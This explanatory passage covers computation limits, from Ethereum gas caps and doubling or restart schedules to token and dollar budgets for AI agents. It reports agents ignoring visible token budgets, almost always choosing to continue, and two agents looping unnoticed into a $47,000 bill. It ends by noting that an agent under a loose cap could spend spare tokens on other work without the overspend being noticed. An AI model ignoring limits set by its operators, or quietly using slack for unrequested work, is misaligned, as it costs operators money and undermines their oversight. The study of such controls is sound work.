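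The network also caps every transaction at 2^24 gas, or about 16.8 million. According to Wahrstätter's *Fusaka Update* (2025), a single transaction could previously use a whole block's allowance of about 45 million gas, which made attacks easier and prevented parallel processing. The cap is therefore based on what the network can handle rather than what any transaction needs. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (2025) found that the cap would have affected only 0.04% of about 252 million earlier transactions. The affected transactions had an average limit of 24.7 million gas and used 17.7 million, and 19% of them had unnecessarily high limits.

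Timing analysis and gas estimates give a limit for a particular program, not for the task it performs. If the program multiplies two 1,024-digit numbers by the school method, the limit will allow for more than a million single-digit multiplications, even though Karatsuba's method needs only 59,049.

### Doubling the budget

When nobody knows a sufficient limit, an operator can start with a tiny budget and keep doubling it. Suppose a solver has no randomness, so it always takes the same steps on a given instance, and its least sufficient budget is b steps. The operator gives it 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, starting afresh each time, until it produces an answer that passes a check. The first sufficient budget, 2^k, is less than 2b, because otherwise half of it would have been enough. The budgets up to and including that one add up to

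1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1,

which is less than 4b.

The worst cases occur when a budget falls just short of b. If b is 1,025, the first eleven attempts use 2,047 steps without success. The twelfth has a budget of 2,048 steps, which brings the total to 4,095, just under four times b. If the solver stops as soon as it finishes, it uses 3,072 steps in total, just under three times b.

Theorists study this as online bidding, where each bid represents a budget. Bidding continues until one bid reaches a hidden threshold, and every bid counts toward the total. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (2026) gives 4 as the lowest ratio of total to threshold that a fixed schedule can guarantee. Choosing the schedule at random lowers the average ratio to e, about 2.72. One way is to start with a random budget and make each later one e times the last. The successful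 budget is then 1.72 times the threshold on average, and the sum of all the budgets is 1.58 times the successful one, so the total averages 2.72 times the threshold. Individual totals can still be much higher, and *A Primal-Dual Approach to Randomized Online Bidding with Tail Constraints* (2026) notes that limiting the chance of a large overrun may raise the average.

Doubling the limit works only if the operator can recognise success. A sorting program stops when the list is in order, so stopping shows that it has succeeded. A language model can give an answer at almost any budget, so someone has to check the answer. Checking is easy for factoring, but there is no quick test of whether a market research brief is correct and complete. Without a check, the operator may accept a wrong answer from an early attempt or keep doubling after a right one.

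An unreliable check is also a problem, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If the check has a 1% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten wrong answers passes is almost 10%.

### Restarting a random solver

Doubling can fail badly when the solver makes random choices. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives the example of a solver that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. The best strategy is to stop it after one second and restart it with new random choices, which takes 100 seconds on average. Doubling needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success, and the first 68 would together take over nine trillion years.

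In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman showed that if the operator knows the distribution of running times, the best strategy is always to restart after the same time t. A failed attempt doesn't affect the next one, so there is no reason to change the cutoff. If T is the running time of one attempt, the average total is

E[T | T ≤ t] + t × P(T > t)/P(T ≤ t).

The E term is the average length of a successful attempt, and the rest is the average time lost to failed ones. Restarting at a cutoff can turn an infinite average total time into a small one. For the heavy-tailed distribution discussed earlier, whose shortest possible time is t₀, the best cutoff is about 2.9t₀, which gives an average total of about 5.8t₀.

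Luby and his co-authors also found a schedule for solvers whose distribution is unknown. It begins

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the schedule repeats all the runs so far, then adds one run whose length is the next power of two. When that new longest run ends, the schedule has spent the same total time on runs of every length. If the best fixed cutoff takes R seconds on average, this schedule takes at most a constant times R log R, and no schedule can improve on that for all solvers by more than a constant factor. In Ashur and Har-Peled's example, the first 100 runs take at most 280 seconds.

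Ashur and Har-Peled offer a simpler alternative with nearly the same performance. It runs the solver repeatedly, each time for a whole number of seconds t chosen at random with probability proportional to 1/t².

These guarantees compare a schedule with the best way of restarting. *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) notes that Luby's schedule can still be worse than not restarting at all. If a solver always takes 1,000 steps, Luby's schedule spends 10,240 steps on shorter runs before it allows a run of 1,024. The solver then finishes after a total of 11,240 steps, compared with 2,023 when the limit doubles after each failed run.

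### Answers at any time

A contract algorithm must be given its budget before it starts, and may not produce a useful answer until it has used that budget. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far. Ye and Tan (2026) argue in *Agent Contracts* that setting an AI agent's limits in advance makes the agent a kind of contract algorithm.

Doubling turns a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The operator runs it with budgets of 1, 2, 4 seconds and so on, keeping the answer from the last completed run. If an interruption comes after 4,000 seconds, that is the 1,024-second run, which had more than a quarter of the elapsed time. The operator doesn't need to check whether an answer is right, as long as longer runs give answers at least as good. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) notes that choosing the budgets is the same mathematical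 problem as online bidding.

However, it may not be worth continuing until the task is finished. The value of computation is the expected benefit of computing further minus the cost, and the rule is to continue while that value is positive. Suppose a finished brief is worth $5, and another $1 of computation has probability p of finishing it. Continuing makes sense if 5p is greater than 1, which means p must be above 20%. The money already spent doesn't matter, because stopping won't recover it.

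Looking only one step ahead can end the work too early. If spending one more dollar cannot finish the brief but spending three more certainly will, a rule based only on the next dollar stops the work immediately. The rule also depends on how much each customer values the answer, so two customers with the same task could get different budgets.

### Predicting the cost

Predictions work best for a familiar solver on familiar instances. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* derives restart times from the solver's recorded running times. Restart times taken directly from these records gave an average speedup of 1.39, while those calculated from fitted curves gave at most 1.30. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* describes how to choose one schedule from earlier instances, with limits on how much worse it can do on new ones.

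Ye and Tan summarise three systems that manage the length of language models' reasoning. TALE puts a token budget in the prompt, which reduced token use by 68% and accuracy by less than 5%, but models often exceeded the budget when it was tight. SelfBudgeter has the model predict how many tokens a problem will take, based on the problem's complexity. BudgetThinker uses reinforcement learning, and markers inserted as the model writes, to keep the model close to a given budget. Keeping to a budget is a different skill from predicting the right one. Lee and colleagues found with GPT-4o that a model's estimate of its own minimum may only loosely match the threshold.

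An operator can use an unreliable prediction without giving up a worst-case guarantee. If the prediction is 1,000 tokens, the operator can choose a doubling schedule that includes it (…, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, …). The total used across all attempts is then at most twice the necessary budget if the prediction is exactly right, and at most four times if it is wrong. Increasing the budget in larger steps lowers the total when the prediction is right but raises the worst-case total.

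| Each budget compared with the last | Total if the prediction is right | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times what is needed | 4 times what is needed |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 4.5 times |
| 5 times | 1.25 times | 6.25 times |

*Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* proves that no fixed schedule offers a better trade-off. These guarantees apply to solvers without randomness. A language model's token use can double between runs, so the guarantees are only a guide for language models.

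### Limits on AI agents

Ye and Tan report that in late 2025, two agents in a research system got caught in a loop of requests for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan compared eight software frameworks for building agents and found that all of them could limit an agent's running time and number of steps, but none had a built-in limit on cost.

Some other products now pause a task at its cap and let the operator resume it. The dollar cap that Avilla demonstrated covers every thread in a session, including any helper agents. When the session reached the cap, it paused with its files and conversation intact, and Avilla could continue it by raising the cap. Pausing is more efficient than the doubling strategy above because the agent doesn't repeat any work. An operator can start with a low cap and raise it several times, and the only drawback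 is the delay.

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated environments, also offers a cost limit that an agent shares with its helpers. The software keeps the running total in memory, so restarting the server resets it to zero, even if the conversation resumes where it stopped. The software also doesn't enforce the limit when the agent runs through an external program.

Anthropic's task budgets, by contrast, are advisory. The countdown shown to the model covers its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer, but counts text only once, even if later requests repeat it. By this count, the model uses 19,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget in an example with three requests.

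| Limit | What applies it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum gas limit | The network | The program stops and its changes are undone |
| Maximum output per request | Anthropic's platform | The text ends, even mid-sentence |
| Dollar cap on a session | Anthropic's platform | The session pauses after the current request |
| Task budget | The model | The model should wrap up, but may go over |

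The maximum output applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the total output of a job that can make any number of requests. With a maximum of 64,000 tokens, ten requests could produce 640,000.

Anthropic suggests choosing a task budget by first running a representative sample of jobs without one and recording how many tokens each uses. The initial budget is the 99th percentile, which only one job in a hundred exceeds. Developers can then adjust it, though not below 20,000 tokens. This is a sensible way to avoid interrupting jobs, but it measures how many tokens the model usually uses, including any waste, and deliberately leaves most jobs with tokens to spare.

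### Do agents pay attention to a budget?

In 2026 the financial software company Ramp tested whether coding agents respond to a token limit they can see, and reported the results in *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. Ramp gave GPT-5.4 programming tasks with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. The prompt included a running count of tokens used and a warning that exceeding the budget would fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the budget. Their token use and success rates barely changed, even when the researchers told them that using more tokens would lower their score. The agents also had a tool for requesting more budget but did not use it in over 5,000 turns.

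The researchers then stopped the agent at the limit and made it choose whether to continue. It chose to continue 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% when the prompt presented both options neutrally. An agent told to finish a task has little reason to stop early, so this is a poor test of whether it can judge its chances of success.

Ramp therefore had a separate model, the controller, decide whether the agent should continue. The controller received the task and a summary of the work so far. Continuing scored 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, while stopping always scored 1/2. By the value-of-computation rule, the controller should continue only if the chance of success is above 1/2. The test had 100 tasks, half of which would succeed with more budget. In some versions, the controller also received advice from a "colleague" that was always right or always wrong.

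| Controller | Correct without advice | With good advice | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 90% | 34% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the researchers told the controllers each task's actual chance of success, all six were right every time, so the difficulty was in estimating that chance. Ramp says four of the six approved almost every request, but by its own figures those four stopped 40% to 52% of the tasks that would have failed.

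Ramp concludes that spending controls belong outside the agent. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and newer models may do better. Ramp also tested a counter written into the prompt, not Anthropic's built-in countdown, so the result doesn't settle how well task budgets work. Still, an operator who needs a firm limit can't rely on the model to keep to it.

### What each kind of limit guarantees

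An enforced limit caps whatever it measures, although the request that crosses the limit can overshoot it. Telling the model about a limit without enforcing it may reduce average use, but doesn't guarantee a ceiling. Neither approach guarantees that the system has no more computation than the task requires.

In a car or on Ethereum, leftover computation does little harm because the program is fixed. If an airbag program's time limit is 30% too high, the program has no instructions for using the extra time, so it finishes early and the processor waits or starts its next scheduled job. On Ethereum, unused gas goes back to the sender.

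A language model's instructions don't fix its steps in the same way. Suppose an agent usually needs 40,000 tokens for a job, and its operator enforces a cap at the 99th percentile, 200,000 tokens. The agent could finish the job and spend up to 160,000 tokens on something else without exceeding the cap. The operator might notice a bill five times the usual size, but not an extra 40 tokens, 0.1% of the usual amount.
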